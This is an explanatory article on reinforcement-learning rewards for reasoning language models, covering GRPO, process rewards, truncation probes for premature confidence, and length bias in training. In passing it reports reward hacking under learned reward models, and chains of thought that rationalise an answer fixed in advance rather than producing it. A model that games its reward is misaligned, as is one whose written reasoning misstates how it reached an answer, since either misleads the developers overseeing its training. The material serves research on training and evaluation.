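# Reinforcement learning that rewards multi-step deliberation and penalises premature answers in reasoning models

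## How reinforcement learning trains a model to reason step by step

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Developers produce this behaviour largely through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, a program scores each attempt, and a training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. In the simplest version, the score depends only on whether the final answer is right. Rewards for multi-step deliberation add a term to that score that favours careful reasoning over hasty answers.

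These rewards vary in design, and no single algorithm is standard. In *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) surveyed more than 250 papers and sorted the rewards by whether they come from a learned model, a fixed rule or the model being trained. They warn that reported gains are hard to interpret because results depend on the algorithm, data and sampling procedure as well as the reward. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of how to assign credit within a long attempt, lists several competing methods just for scoring single steps. Most published experiments use models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), compared with 671 billion for DeepSeek-R1, so it matters which model a result comes from.

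OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced the model o1 on 12 September 2024. On that year's AIME, a competition for strong American high-school students, o1 solved 74% of the problems on average, compared with 12% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o. o1's accuracy rose both with more reinforcement learning and with more thinking time per question. The announcement left out the training algorithm, and OpenAI hid the raw reasoning from users. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published much of a working training method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The first version, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, learned without any human-written examples of reasoning. During training, its accuracy on the same AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% and its answers grew longer.

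### Tokens, chains of thought and rollouts

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each time, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far, and software draws one at random according to those probabilities. The model can therefore produce many different texts in response to the same problem.

The text a model writes before its final answer is called the chain of thought. Writing out intermediate steps can help because each token becomes input for the tokens that follow, so the model can use a partial result in later steps. In its prompt for R1-Zero, DeepSeek told the model to put its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another, but didn't specify how to reason. A rollout is one complete attempt, from the first token of the chain of thought through the answer.

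An outcome reward gives each rollout a single number, typically 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. In mathematics, the model puts its answer in a box and a short program compares it with the known solution. In programming, a compiler runs the submitted code against test cases. DeepSeek added a format reward for using the markers properly, weighted equally with the accuracy reward. Neither reward measures the quality of the reasoning, so a lucky guess receives the same reward as a careful derivation.

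### One training step

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, each using 16 rollouts for each of 32 problems, or 512 in all. To save time, it generated 8,192 rollouts at once and split them at random into 16 batches, one per step. A checker assigned each rollout a reward, which the algorithm converted into an advantage, a measure of how much better or worse the rollout did than the others on the same problem. At each step, the algorithm changed the parameters slightly to make tokens more probable if they came from rollouts with a positive advantage and less probable if the advantage was negative. After all 16 batches, the updated model generated the next set of rollouts.

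The algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For a group of rollouts on one problem, with rewards r, the advantage of rollout i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

where std is the standard deviation within the group. Take eight rollouts, two of them correct. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each correct rollout gets (1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58. Had six of the eight been correct, the numbers would swap: +0.58 for a correct rollout and −1.73 for a wrong one. So a success counts for most on problems the model usually fails, and a failure counts for most on problems it usually solves.

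If all eight rollouts succeed or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and the problem contributes no outcome signal. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) explains that DAPO, a popular variant of GRPO, therefore keeps only groups with at least one correct and one incorrect rollout.

The older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), needs a second network, usually about as large as the model itself, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO uses the group average instead and saves the memory. It keeps PPO's brake on large changes. For each token the algorithm computes a ratio ρ, the token's probability under the new parameters divided by its probability under the old ones, and it maximises

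min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A)

If ε is 0.2, for example, raising the probability of a token in a good rollout stops increasing the objective once that probability has grown by 20%. The original version also subtracts a penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model. Some later work, including *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), drops that penalty. That paper keeps the same advantage formula and applies it to a model that uses tools.

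Under an outcome reward, every token in a rollout receives the same advantage, and this motivates much of the later research. If a correct rollout contains a blunder that didn't affect the answer, the blunder's tokens still receive +1.73. Such rollouts seem to be common. In *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning*, Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's o3-mini to audit the chains of thought of 32-billion-parameter models. On MuSR, a benchmark of multi-step reasoning, o3-mini flagged at least one flaw in 67.2% of the samples with correct answers. Automated auditors make mistakes, but on another benchmark o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 agreed on whether there was any flaw in 83.8% of samples.

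### Outcome rewards and process rewards

A process reward scores the reasoning steps as well as the final answer. The step scores usually come from a process reward model, a second network trained to judge whether a step is sound given the steps before it. In *DeepSeekMath*, the algorithm normalises the step scores across the group, and each token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores from its own step to the end. Suppose a rollout has three steps with normalised scores of +1.0, −0.5 and +0.8. Tokens in step one get +1.3, those in step two get +0.3, and those in step three get +0.8. The bad middle step still gets a slightly positive advantage because the score of the good step after it is included in the sum, but it is reinforced much less than the other two.

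There is decent evidence that scoring each step provides information that scoring only the final answer does not. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) compared reward models by having each pick the best of 500 candidate solutions, and process supervision did better than outcome supervision at every amount of training data. Choosing among finished solutions is less demanding of a reward model than providing the rewards for training. *DeepSeekMath* used reward models to train a model with 1.3 billion parameters, and process rewards again did better than outcome rewards.

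DeepSeek nevertheless trained R1-Zero without learned reward models. Its researchers had observed that such models invite reward hacking, where the model under training raises its score without doing the task better, and that retraining the reward model to keep up takes a lot of computing power. *VeriGate* (2026) similarly notes that a trustworthy answer-checker is hard to exploit but gives no direct information about which steps helped, while a process reward model gives that information but can be biased or badly calibrated. Process reward models can also assign high scores to solutions that read fluently but are wrong. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tries to limit this problem by adjusting the process scores according to the outcome. The human labels behind these models are also expensive and imperfect. *DeepSeekMath* reports that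 about 20% of the annotations in PRM800K, a carefully made set of step labels, are wrong.

Outcome rewards can also act as a form of process supervision. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a model to judge whether solutions are correct and rewards only the final verdict. Since checking the steps makes a correct verdict more likely, the training strengthens step-checking in the judge's chain of thought without using step labels.

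### Changing the reward or changing the advantage

To encourage a behaviour other than correctness, developers can add an extra term to the reward before GRPO normalises it, or to the advantage afterwards. The wrong choice can ruin a training run.

Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, ran into the problem when they tried to get a model to run code earlier in its rollouts. They first added a small timing term to the reward of correct rollouts that contained code. In a simplified case, eight rollouts are all correct and four of them earn a bonus of 0.01. The rewards are then 1.01 and 1.00, with a mean of 1.005 and a standard deviation of 0.005. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of +1 and −1. These advantages depend only on the bonus, so training makes the four correct rollouts without it less likely. A bonus of 0.0001 would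 give the same advantages, because the standard deviation shrinks in proportion. In the actual experiment, on Qwen3-8B, the training reward collapsed.

The fix was to compute the correctness advantage first, then add the timing term, with its magnitude capped at a fraction k of that advantage. With k = 0.7, a correct rollout at +1.73 ends up between +0.52 and +2.94, so it always stays positive. When all eight rollouts are correct, the correctness advantage is zero, so the cap is zero and the timing term disappears. *AdaTIR* (2026) caps its extra signals in a similar way.

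Gai and colleagues set no cap on the penalty for early commitment that they subtract from the advantage. Their penalty can still have an effect when every rollout in a group has the same outcome, which is useful on very hard problems, but a correct rollout is not guaranteed to keep a positive advantage.

### Rollouts that run code

In tool-integrated reasoning, unlike in the rollouts described so far, some of the text comes from outside the model. *ReTool* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes the loop. The model writes some reasoning, then a block of code between two markers. When it writes the closing marker, generation pauses and a sandbox (an isolated environment where faulty code can do no damage) runs the program. The software pastes the output into the text between two further markers, and the model continues with more reasoning and code or a final answer.

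For example, a model asked for the number of primes below 10,000 might write a short Python loop, get an error about a misspelled variable, correct the line, get 1229, and then answer. Feng and colleagues put error messages in the text as well as results so that the model can repair its code. Using the tool is optional. *Discovery and Reinforcement of Tool-Integrated Reasoning Chains via Rollout Trees* (2026) reproduces a prompt that allows the model to "selectively write executable Python code", so a rollout may contain many calls or none.

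The one change training needs is to mask the sandbox's output. That output is part of the rollout, but the model did not choose its tokens, so Feng and colleagues compute the update only from the tokens the model wrote. The reward can stay as simple as before. *ReTool* gives +1 for a correct final answer and −1 otherwise, with no extra reward for code that runs.

Code also makes length a less reliable measure of effort, because a short rollout with a good program may contain more checking than a very long one without. Lin and Xu point out that a loop over ten million numbers takes a few dozen tokens to write, while checking the same numbers one by one in prose would overflow any context window, the limit on how much text a model can handle at once.

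### Three ways of answering too early

Researchers criticise models for at least three kinds of premature answer, and a reward that fixes one may have no effect on the others or make them worse.

The most obvious way for a model to answer prematurely is to write too little. Gai and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, it can make 936 from 467, 55 and 524 with 467 + 524 − 55. At some points in training, the model skipped the reasoning and wrote only the final equation. A reward for length addresses at least this problem.

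Premature confidence is harder to see, because the chain of thought may be long and look careful. The model settles on an answer at the start and uses the remaining text to rationalise it. Gai and colleagues detect this by cutting the chain of thought off at successive points and asking the model for an answer each time. In one healthy example, the model's confidence rose from 12% to 99% as the derivation proceeded, whereas premature confidence is high from the beginning. Rewarding the model for using more tokens would do little here, since it can fill them with more rationalisation.

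A model can also underthink, which means dropping a promising line of reasoning before following it through. *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from QwQ-32B-Preview, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. Its first idea, complete after 411 tokens, could have led to the solution, but the model tried two dozen other approaches over the next 7,270 tokens and ended with a guess.

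How common this is remains less certain. Wang and colleagues report that over 70% of wrong responses contained at least one line of thought that could have reached the right answer. They used other language models to judge this, and in a check on 90 examples those models were right only about 82% of the time. The more often a response changes direction, the more chances the judging model has to approve a bad idea by mistake, so the 70% figure is probably too high. Their finding about length is easier to trust. Across the models they studied, wrong responses used on average 225% more tokens than correct ones, so a reward based only on length would favour rambling responses.

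## Testing whether a model answers too early

Tests range from counting tokens that a developer has already generated, which takes little effort, to editing a network's internal activity, which takes much more. Results from the easier tests are easy to misread, and the tests that take more work often measure something narrower than what people want to know.

### Comparing the lengths of right and wrong answers

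The easiest test compares the average length of right and wrong answers. If answering too early caused most errors, wrong answers should be shorter, but in reasoning models they are usually longer. Wang and colleagues found that wrong answers from these models were 225% longer than right ones and switched between lines of thought 418% more often. The conventional models they tested, such as Llama-3.3-70B, showed no significant difference in length. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) reports that on the MATH dataset wrong responses averaged over 6,000 tokens and right ones under 3,000.

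Wrong responses tend to be longer than right ones, partly because hard problems produce both long attempts and failures. To control for difficulty, *ShorterBetter* (2025) compares attempts at the same problem. It draws ten responses to each of 150 mathematics problems and keeps only the problems with a mix of right and wrong answers. Wrong responses were still longer, by 5,541 tokens on a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 5,910 on a 7-billion-parameter one. Difficulty therefore doesn't fully explain the gap, but this doesn't show that the extra length caused the errors. A model that goes wrong early may keep writing because nothing it tries works.

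The token limit also distorts the comparison, because rollouts that hit it are the longest in the sample and many have no answer to mark. Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, set a limit of 4,096 tokens on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and 41% of rollouts reached it. Across all rollouts, accuracy fell by 9.1 points for every additional 512 tokens, compared with 2.4 points among rollouts that ended on their own.

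Graphs of accuracy against thinking time can mislead because they often average over only the rollouts still running at each point. If three of four running rollouts have the right answer and two of those three finish, accuracy among the rollouts still running drops from 75% to 50%, although no answer has changed. On a 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy among running rollouts fell by 4.4 points between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens. The rollouts that kept going improved by 20.0 points, but the loss of finished rollouts from the average lowered it by 24.4 points.

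A token limit can also change the conclusion of a test for early commitment. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) describes a model that recommends walking to a car wash without working out how the car will get there. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, turning on the model's thinking mode seemed to reduce these mistakes to 45–95% of rollouts, depending on the condition. But 35 rollouts had no answer, 31 of them because the limit cut off the reasoning. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, the error rate was 85–100% and the apparent benefit disappeared.

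### Counting abandoned lines of thought

If wrong answers are long, the next thing to check is whether the model keeps changing direction. Wang and colleagues had Llama-3.3-70B split each response at words such as "alternatively", ignoring cases where the word was only a habit of style. Other models then judged which of the resulting thoughts could have led to the right answer. The underthinking score of a wrong response is

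1 − (tokens up to the end of the first correct thought) / (all tokens)

and it is zero if the response contains no correct thought. The QwQ-32B-Preview response whose first idea was good has a score of 1 − 411/7,681 ≈ 0.95. Any mistake by the judging models goes straight into the score. It also depends heavily on the benchmark: DeepSeek-R1 averaged 65.4 (out of 100) on the hardest MATH-500 problems and 37.0 on AIME 2024.

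*SmartSwitch* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses a cruder measure, the number of thoughts shorter than some threshold, such as 100 tokens. It doesn't require judging whether a thought was correct, but it treats quickly rejecting a bad idea the same as abandoning a good one. Long responses also have more chances to accumulate short thoughts.

A better test is to discourage switching and see whether accuracy improves. Wang and colleagues did this without retraining. During the first 600 tokens of each thought, they subtracted 3 from the logits of words that signal a switch. Logits are the raw scores a model converts into token probabilities, so this divided the odds of those words by about 20. On AIME 2024, accuracy rose from 38.3% to 44.1% for QwQ-32B-Preview and from 73.8% to 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1.

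Removing more switches did not bring a larger gain in accuracy. DeepSeek-R1 gained one point when its switching words fell from 13.8 to 5.7 per response, while QwQ gained almost six when its switching words fell only from 16.1 to 13.9. Most of the switches that the penalty removed from DeepSeek-R1 were probably harmless. When DeepSeek-R1 was instead asked in the prompt to finish every idea, its accuracy fell to 72.4%.

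*SmartSwitch* intervenes more selectively. When the model changes direction, a process reward model scores the thought it has just dropped. If the score exceeds 0.7, the software rewinds to the end of that thought and inserts a prompt to pursue it further. On AIME 2024, the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1-Distill model improved from 28.9% to 40.0%, and its responses became about 10% shorter. However, the process reward model has 7 billion parameters and supplies outside judgement about which ideas are good, so we can't tell from this result how much the small model would gain from persistence alone.

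### Cutting the chain of thought short

Neither length nor switching reveals premature confidence. The truncation probe that Gai and colleagues use to detect it works as follows:

1. Let the model finish its chain of thought and record its final answer.
2. Mark eleven checkpoints, at 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of the chain's length.
3. At each checkpoint, discard everything after it and prompt the model to answer immediately. Repeat this several times.
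4. Record the fraction of these forced answers that match the final answer from step 1. The eleven fractions form the confidence trajectory.
5. Compute the Spearman rank correlation, ρ, between the fractions and the positions of the checkpoints. It is 1 if agreement rises at every checkpoint and near 0 if there is no trend.

A chain counts as prematurely confident if ρ is below 0.4 and progressively confident otherwise. With ten samples per checkpoint, the probe needs 110 short completions for each chain. It needs no human labels or second model, and because it compares the model with itself, it works on problems with unknown answers.

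However, the correlation uses only ranks, so it discards some important information. A chain whose agreement rises steadily from 92% to 99% gets ρ = 1 and counts as progressive, although the model had nearly decided at the start. A chain can also pass when the model decides suddenly and early. If agreement is 10% before any reasoning and exactly 100% from the next checkpoint onward, ρ is 0.5, which is still above the threshold.

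Models usually seem to decide suddenly. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) forced an answer after every sentence. In gpt-oss-20b, the largest single rise in confidence was typically 4.6 times the next largest. The trajectories are therefore worth examining as well as the correlation. Gai and colleagues also tried a weighted sum that accounts for the level of early confidence, and it agreed with the ρ grouping on more than 87% of samples.

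Forced answers are noisy too. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (Datta, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that on multiple-choice and numeric questions, the answer changed and then changed back within a few sentences about three times per chain. The paper filters out these brief changes by accepting a new answer only after it has held for several consecutive sentences. On Qwen3-4B, the forced answer ever changed in only 32% of queries, and the model wrote another 760 tokens on average after the last change. When the task was to choose one tool from a list, the choice almost never changed.

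A more basic limitation is that a forced answer shows the answer a model would give if it stopped now, which may differ from the one it would reach by continuing. Zhou and colleagues took 90 points at which a model already had the right answer and inserted a sentence claiming an earlier mistake and asserting a wrong answer. Answers forced immediately afterwards were right only 32.2% of the time. When the model was allowed to continue reasoning, its final answer was right 93.6% of the time, compared with 94.4% without the inserted sentence. The remedy is to generate several fresh continuations from the same point and compare their answers with the forced ones, but full continuations take far more compute than short forced answers.

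### Whether early confidence goes with bad reasoning

Gai and colleagues applied the probe to Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, then used o3-mini to check their reasoning chains. o3-mini split each chain into single statements and compared each one with the question and the earlier statements. One flagged chain answered a question about what committing murder could prevent someone from doing. The chain included the statement that murder causes people to go to jail rather than preventing it, but the model then chose "go to jail".

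| Benchmark | Flaws per sample, premature | Flaws per sample, progressive | Samples with any flaw, premature vs progressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSQA (common sense) | 0.47 | 0.17 | 40.0% vs 16.2% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 2.78 | 2.50 | 91.5% vs 81.9% |
| LSAT (law-school admission) | 5.84 | 4.36 | about 94% in both |
| MuSR (multi-step reasoning) | 1.14 | 1.05 | 66.1% vs 63.3% |

The relationship is strong on CSQA but weak on MuSR, where the order of the two groups reverses at some thresholds. The MuSR result matters more for improving multi-step deliberation, because MuSR was built to require several steps of reasoning, while CSQA mostly tests everyday knowledge.

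Wrong answers tend to come with flawed reasoning whatever the confidence trajectory, so Gai and colleagues repeated the comparison on correct answers only. On CSQA, prematurely confident samples had flaws more often than progressive ones at all nine thresholds they tried, but the size of the gap depended a lot on the threshold. At the default of 0.4, 10.0% of prematurely confident samples had a flaw, compared with 4.8% of progressive ones. The gap was widest at 0.5 (12.5% against 3.7%) and nearly disappeared at 0.75 (5.9% against 4.9%).

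The effect was also smaller when DeepSeek-R1 was the judge, with CSQA figures of 30.0% and 20.4%. On the other three benchmarks, DeepSeek-R1 flagged about 90% or more of the samples, so the share of samples with any flaw no longer distinguished the groups.

Some of the flagged flaws are doubtful. In one example, the model had to choose which idea a man named James might not like. It wrote that James would probably favour "control model" and answered "manual". The auditor called this a contradiction, but it is consistent, since James could like the first option and not the second. Anyone who uses an automated auditor should read a sample of its verdicts.

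### A model that had stopped writing its reasoning

By reading a few rollouts, a developer can find out whether a model skips its reasoning. In one example from Gai and colleagues' Countdown training, the model had to make 406 from 261, 278, 194 and 229. It wrote a single equation that equals 504, then repeated its closing tag dozens of times.

The researchers tested whether a model that skips its written reasoning still works the problem out internally. They took a checkpoint (a saved version of the model) that did this, added "Please verbalize your thinking process" to the prompt, and compared it on 100 problems with a model that had kept reasoning in full. The first model solved 59% of the problems and the second solved 98%. The auditor found 169 flaws in the first model's reasoning and 2 in the second's. In one case, the first model explained that four ones add up to 4, then submitted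 an expression that included a zero and came to 3.

So asking for an explanation did not restore the missing reasoning. The experiment can't measure how much accuracy the model lost by skipping its reasoning, because it compares two differently trained models, one of which was given an unfamiliar instruction.

In the probe results from this comparison, only 45% of the forced model's samples had ρ above 0.4, compared with 76% for the other model. But on Countdown the researchers measured agreement with a correct solution instead of the model's own final answer. A rollout that never finds the solution therefore has a flat trajectory and is classed as premature, even if the model never settled on an answer. The forced model got 41% of the problems wrong, so some of the difference probably comes from failures to find a solution.

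In a further test of a checkpoint that still wrote long reasoning, 37.3% of prematurely confident samples contained flaws, compared with 11.8% of progressive ones. The progressive group had only 17 samples, so 11.8% is two samples.

### When a wrong answer takes hold

Truncation can also show when a wrong answer took the lead. In *The Image Still Has a Say*, Pan, Xu and Shen (2026) examined this in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reasons about images. They computed the probability of every multiple-choice option at five checkpoints in the reasoning chain. They counted an error as premature if the wrong option was in the lead by the midpoint and stayed there. On average across five sets of questions, 33.8% of errors were premature.

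In the other two thirds or so of errors, the wrong answer took hold later. The study covers only errors, so it has no matching figure for correct answers. If the right option also takes an early lead in a third of correct rollouts, early commitment doesn't help identify which answers to distrust. A quarter of the way through, the wrong option led by only 0.285 to 0.266 on average, so the model was closer to undecided than confident.

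Automatic measures work worst on wrong answers. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) tests how well behavioural measures identify unfaithful chains of thought, meaning those that didn't produce the answer. Each measure's score is how often it ranks an unfaithful chain above a faithful one, so 0.5 is chance. The measures scored 0.63 to 0.67 on correct answers, but none was detectably better than chance on wrong answers, which accounted for 69% of the unfaithful chains. A language model prompted to act as a judge did better, scoring 0.830 on correct answers and 0.679 on wrong ones.

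### Easy questions and the problem of cause

The main objection to the truncation probe is that early confidence is often justified. If a question only requires recall and the model has learned the answer, high confidence at the start is appropriate, and a reward that penalised it would penalise the model for having learned the answer.

The best evidence for this objection comes from *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026), which studied DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. It compared forced answers with a small classifier that predicts the final answer from the network's internal activity and a separate language model that reads only the text so far. On MMLU, which mostly tests recall, the classifier and the forced answers were accurate from the beginning, long before a decision appeared in the text. On the much harder GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started near chance and improved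 gradually. When asked what "New World Order" meant, DeepSeek-R1 was over 90% confident internally from its first step, but it wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through the four options three times.

Larger models in the DeepSeek-R1 family also settled on MMLU answers earlier, as one would expect if they simply know more. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* raised the same concern in 2024, reporting that a related measure of unfaithfulness rose almost linearly with accuracy. It also found that weak models can look unfaithful because they favour a particular answer position, so shuffling the options helps.

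One fix is to leave out questions the model can answer without reasoning. Scalena and colleagues did this and still found early commitment. In their tests, gemma-4-26B-A4B-it often reached its final answer after 13–23% of its tokens, while gpt-oss-20b took 43–68%. Model family affected this timing more than task difficulty did. This seems to conflict with Boppana and colleagues' findings, but the two results may be compatible because dropping the easiest questions removes much of the variation in difficulty.

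The correlation between early confidence and flawed arguments also doesn't show that one causes the other. A question with a tempting wrong option could produce both instant confidence and a bad argument, in which case making the confidence rise more slowly wouldn't improve the argument. Restricting the comparison to correct answers doesn't rule this out. Training against early confidence, which a later section covers, is a more direct test.

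Researchers can also test this without training the model, by altering part of its reasoning and checking whether the answer changes. Scalena and colleagues altered 20% of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's solutions to AIME 2025 problems. The answer stayed the same in 61% of runs when they altered numbers before the point of commitment and removed the text after it, and in 95% when they altered only the numbers after that point. The comparison is somewhat uneven because the second version keeps the original derivation intact, but it is good evidence that the later text had little influence on the answer.

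The most resource-intensive tests edit the network itself. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) removes the component of the internal activity that corresponds to the answer. Removing it changed whether the answer was correct in up to 55% of cases for a 32-billion-parameter model on ProsQA, a logic benchmark. So that component influences the answer, but we can't tell from this result whether the model formed the answer too soon.

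### Choosing a test before changing the reward

For someone deciding whether to change a reward, the following order avoids most of the wasted effort:

1. **Read some rollouts and count those that hit the token limit.** If there are many, raise the limit and generate them again before measuring anything else.
2. **Sample about ten rollouts per problem and compare lengths only on problems with mixed results.** If the wrong answers are short or have no reasoning, the model is skipping work, and no probe is needed to establish that. If they are long, a reward for length is the wrong tool.
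3. **If the long wrong answers keep changing direction, try a switching penalty during generation.** It requires no training. If accuracy on held-out problems doesn't move, a reward against switching is unlikely to be worth the trouble.
4. **If the reasoning looks complete and orderly, run the truncation probe.** Leave out questions the model gets right with no reasoning, shuffle the options, and compare forced answers with the model's own final answer. Plot right and wrong rollouts separately.
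5. **Where confidence is high early, check a hundred or so chains by altering the later reasoning or generating fresh continuations.** If the later reasoning still affects the answer, early confidence is a poor reason to change the reward. If it doesn't, have a judge audit the chains, and check some of its verdicts by hand. Sound reasoning on questions the model already knows calls for shorter answers, if anything.

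Keeping one of these tests out of the reward is also useful, because once training optimises a measure directly, an improvement in that measure is weak evidence that the reasoning got better.

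## What happens to reasoning length when only correct answers are rewarded

DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned to reason at length although its reward didn't depend on length. Other models trained on correctness kept roughly the length they started with, or almost stopped writing out their reasoning. The result depends on the starting model, the training problems, the token limit and the way the training code averages over tokens. A developer should therefore try a plain outcome reward first to see whether the model needs a reward for deliberation, but longer reasoning in that experiment doesn't prove that the model has learned to deliberate.

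### The growth in DeepSeek-R1-Zero

R1-Zero's average response grew steadily longer during training. *DeepSeek-R1* attributes this to the model's own adaptation, as it learned to spend hundreds to thousands of tokens exploring a problem and increasingly reviewed its work and tried alternative solutions. At one point, its use of the word "wait" rose suddenly.

The usual explanation is that longer reasoning succeeds more often. If rollouts in which the model checks its work are more often correct, GRPO reinforces all their tokens, including the ones that began the check. The next batch then contains more checking and more tokens. This explanation requires that correct rollouts on a given problem tend to be longer than incorrect ones.

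*ShorterBetter* found that in models that already reason at length, correct responses are often shorter than incorrect ones, so reinforcing the correct ones should shorten the output. The usual explanation for growing length, that longer responses are more often correct, is more plausible early in training, when responses are short and a single check can fix a wrong answer.

When DeepSeek raised R1-Zero's token limit from 32,768 to 65,536 at step 8,200, both response length and performance jumped, which is some evidence that the extra room helped. Part of the jump in length may be text that the old limit would have cut off, but that wouldn't explain any improvement in reasoning on problems whose responses had always fit.

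Some of the reflective habits were also present before reinforcement learning. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model from which DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, already wrote phrases such as "Aha!" and "Wait, I'm overthinking" when tested on 500 mathematics questions. R1-Zero reflected more often, but its reflective responses were not necessarily more accurate.

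### How GRPO treats long wrong answers

Liu, Chen and colleagues argue that some of the growth comes from the algorithm. In the usual form of GRPO, a rollout with advantage A and n tokens contributes

(1/n) Σₜ min(ρₜA, clip(ρₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A)

to the objective. Dividing by n gives every rollout the same total weight, so each token in a long rollout gets a smaller share. Take the earlier example of eight rollouts, two of them correct, with advantages of +1.73 and −0.58. The table shows the push on each token, multiplied by 1,000 for readability.

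| Rollout | Push per token in GRPO | Push per token in Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, 1,000 tokens | +1.73 | +0.075 |
| Correct, 10,000 tokens | +0.173 | +0.075 |
| Wrong, 1,000 tokens | −0.58 | −0.025 |
| Wrong, 10,000 tokens | −0.058 | −0.025 |

Under GRPO, a wrong answer of 10,000 tokens gets a tenth of the penalty per token that a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens gets. Shorter correct answers are reinforced more strongly per token than longer ones. Over many training steps, wrong answers should therefore get longer and correct answers shorter.

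Dr. GRPO, the corrected version, divides by a constant instead, here 10,000. It also drops the division by the standard deviation, a step that gives extra weight to problems the model nearly always or almost never solves. The numbers in its column no longer vary with length. They are also smaller, but that matters little because a developer can adjust the learning rate.

Liu, Chen and colleagues compared GRPO and Dr. GRPO on Qwen2.5-1.5B with a plain outcome reward. Length rose along with the reward under both algorithms, so GRPO's length bias can't explain all of the growth. But under GRPO, responses kept getting longer after the reward began to level off. Dr. GRPO prevented this, and its wrong answers on the test benchmarks were much shorter, with no loss of accuracy.

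How much this applies to R1-Zero is unclear. The objective printed in *DeepSeek-R1* treats each rollout as a whole and doesn't divide by length, so DeepSeek's own code may not have had the bias, though many attempts to reproduce its results probably did. Liu, Chen and colleagues found that all five open-source PPO implementations they examined divide by length, even though PPO's original objective doesn't.

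If the bias matters, removing wrong answers from training should shorten the output. *RL in Name Only* (2025) used a simpler training method and found that a model trained on both correct and incorrect responses wrote longer outputs than one trained only on correct responses. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) compared training on only correct samples with training on only wrong ones, and found the same performance trends with the unbiased version of GRPO. The bias therefore seems to affect length more than accuracy.

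### The same reward, with length going either way

The loss function (the formula that training minimises) can affect whether responses get longer or shorter. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, a model that reads images, changing only the loss. Its responses got longer with GRPO and much shorter with GSPO, a related algorithm. Training rewarded accuracy and format, and slightly penalised responses that came within 512 tokens of the 4,096-token limit.

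GSPO also divides by length, but it computes one probability ratio for the whole response, so it clips whole responses. With common settings, it clips more wrong responses than correct ones. Correct responses then dominate the update, and among those, dividing by length favours the short ones.

The choice of problems can reverse the trend again. GSPO sharply shortened responses when the model trained on a set of image-based science questions, but lengthened them when the researchers added a set of harder mathematics problems. Both models averaged 43.6 across six benchmarks, so the shorter responses did not visibly lower the average, although the difference in training data means this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length.

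Liu, Yin and colleagues correct GSPO by multiplying each response's loss by its length, which cancels the division by length. On Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, the average response grew from 6,757 to 11,014 tokens and accuracy on AIME 2025 rose from 59.2% to 76.3%. This suggests that the shortening had reduced this model's accuracy. But the correction also changes how much every response contributes to training, so extra reasoning may not account for all of the gain.

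### Negative rewards under PPO

Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, offer a third explanation: wrong answers earn negative rewards, and PPO can reduce its loss on them by making them longer. Their derivation starts from the way PPO estimates the advantage of each token. The value network, V, predicts the reward from the text so far. The surprise at token t is

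δₜ = rₜ + V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

where sₜ is the text before the token and rₜ is any reward that arrives with it. The advantage adds up the surprises from that token onward, shrinking each by a factor λ for every token of distance:

Aₜ = δₜ + λδₜ₊₁ + λ²δₜ₊₂ + …

The derivation assumes that a nonzero reward r arrives only at the last token, and that V changes by at most a small amount ε from one token to the next. Nearly all the surprise then comes at the end. Call it R, the reward minus the value network's last prediction, and assume that it has the same sign as r. A token k places before the end receives λᵏR. Summed over a long response, these contributions approach R/(1 − λ), which is 20R for the common setting λ = 0.95, however long the response is. PPO code then averages over the T tokens, so

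average loss ≈ −R / (T(1 − λ))

plus an error of order ε/(1 − λ). If R is −0.5, the loss is 0.01 for a response of 1,000 tokens and 0.001 for one of 10,000, so the longer failure looks better. If R is +0.5, the signs flip and the shorter success looks better.

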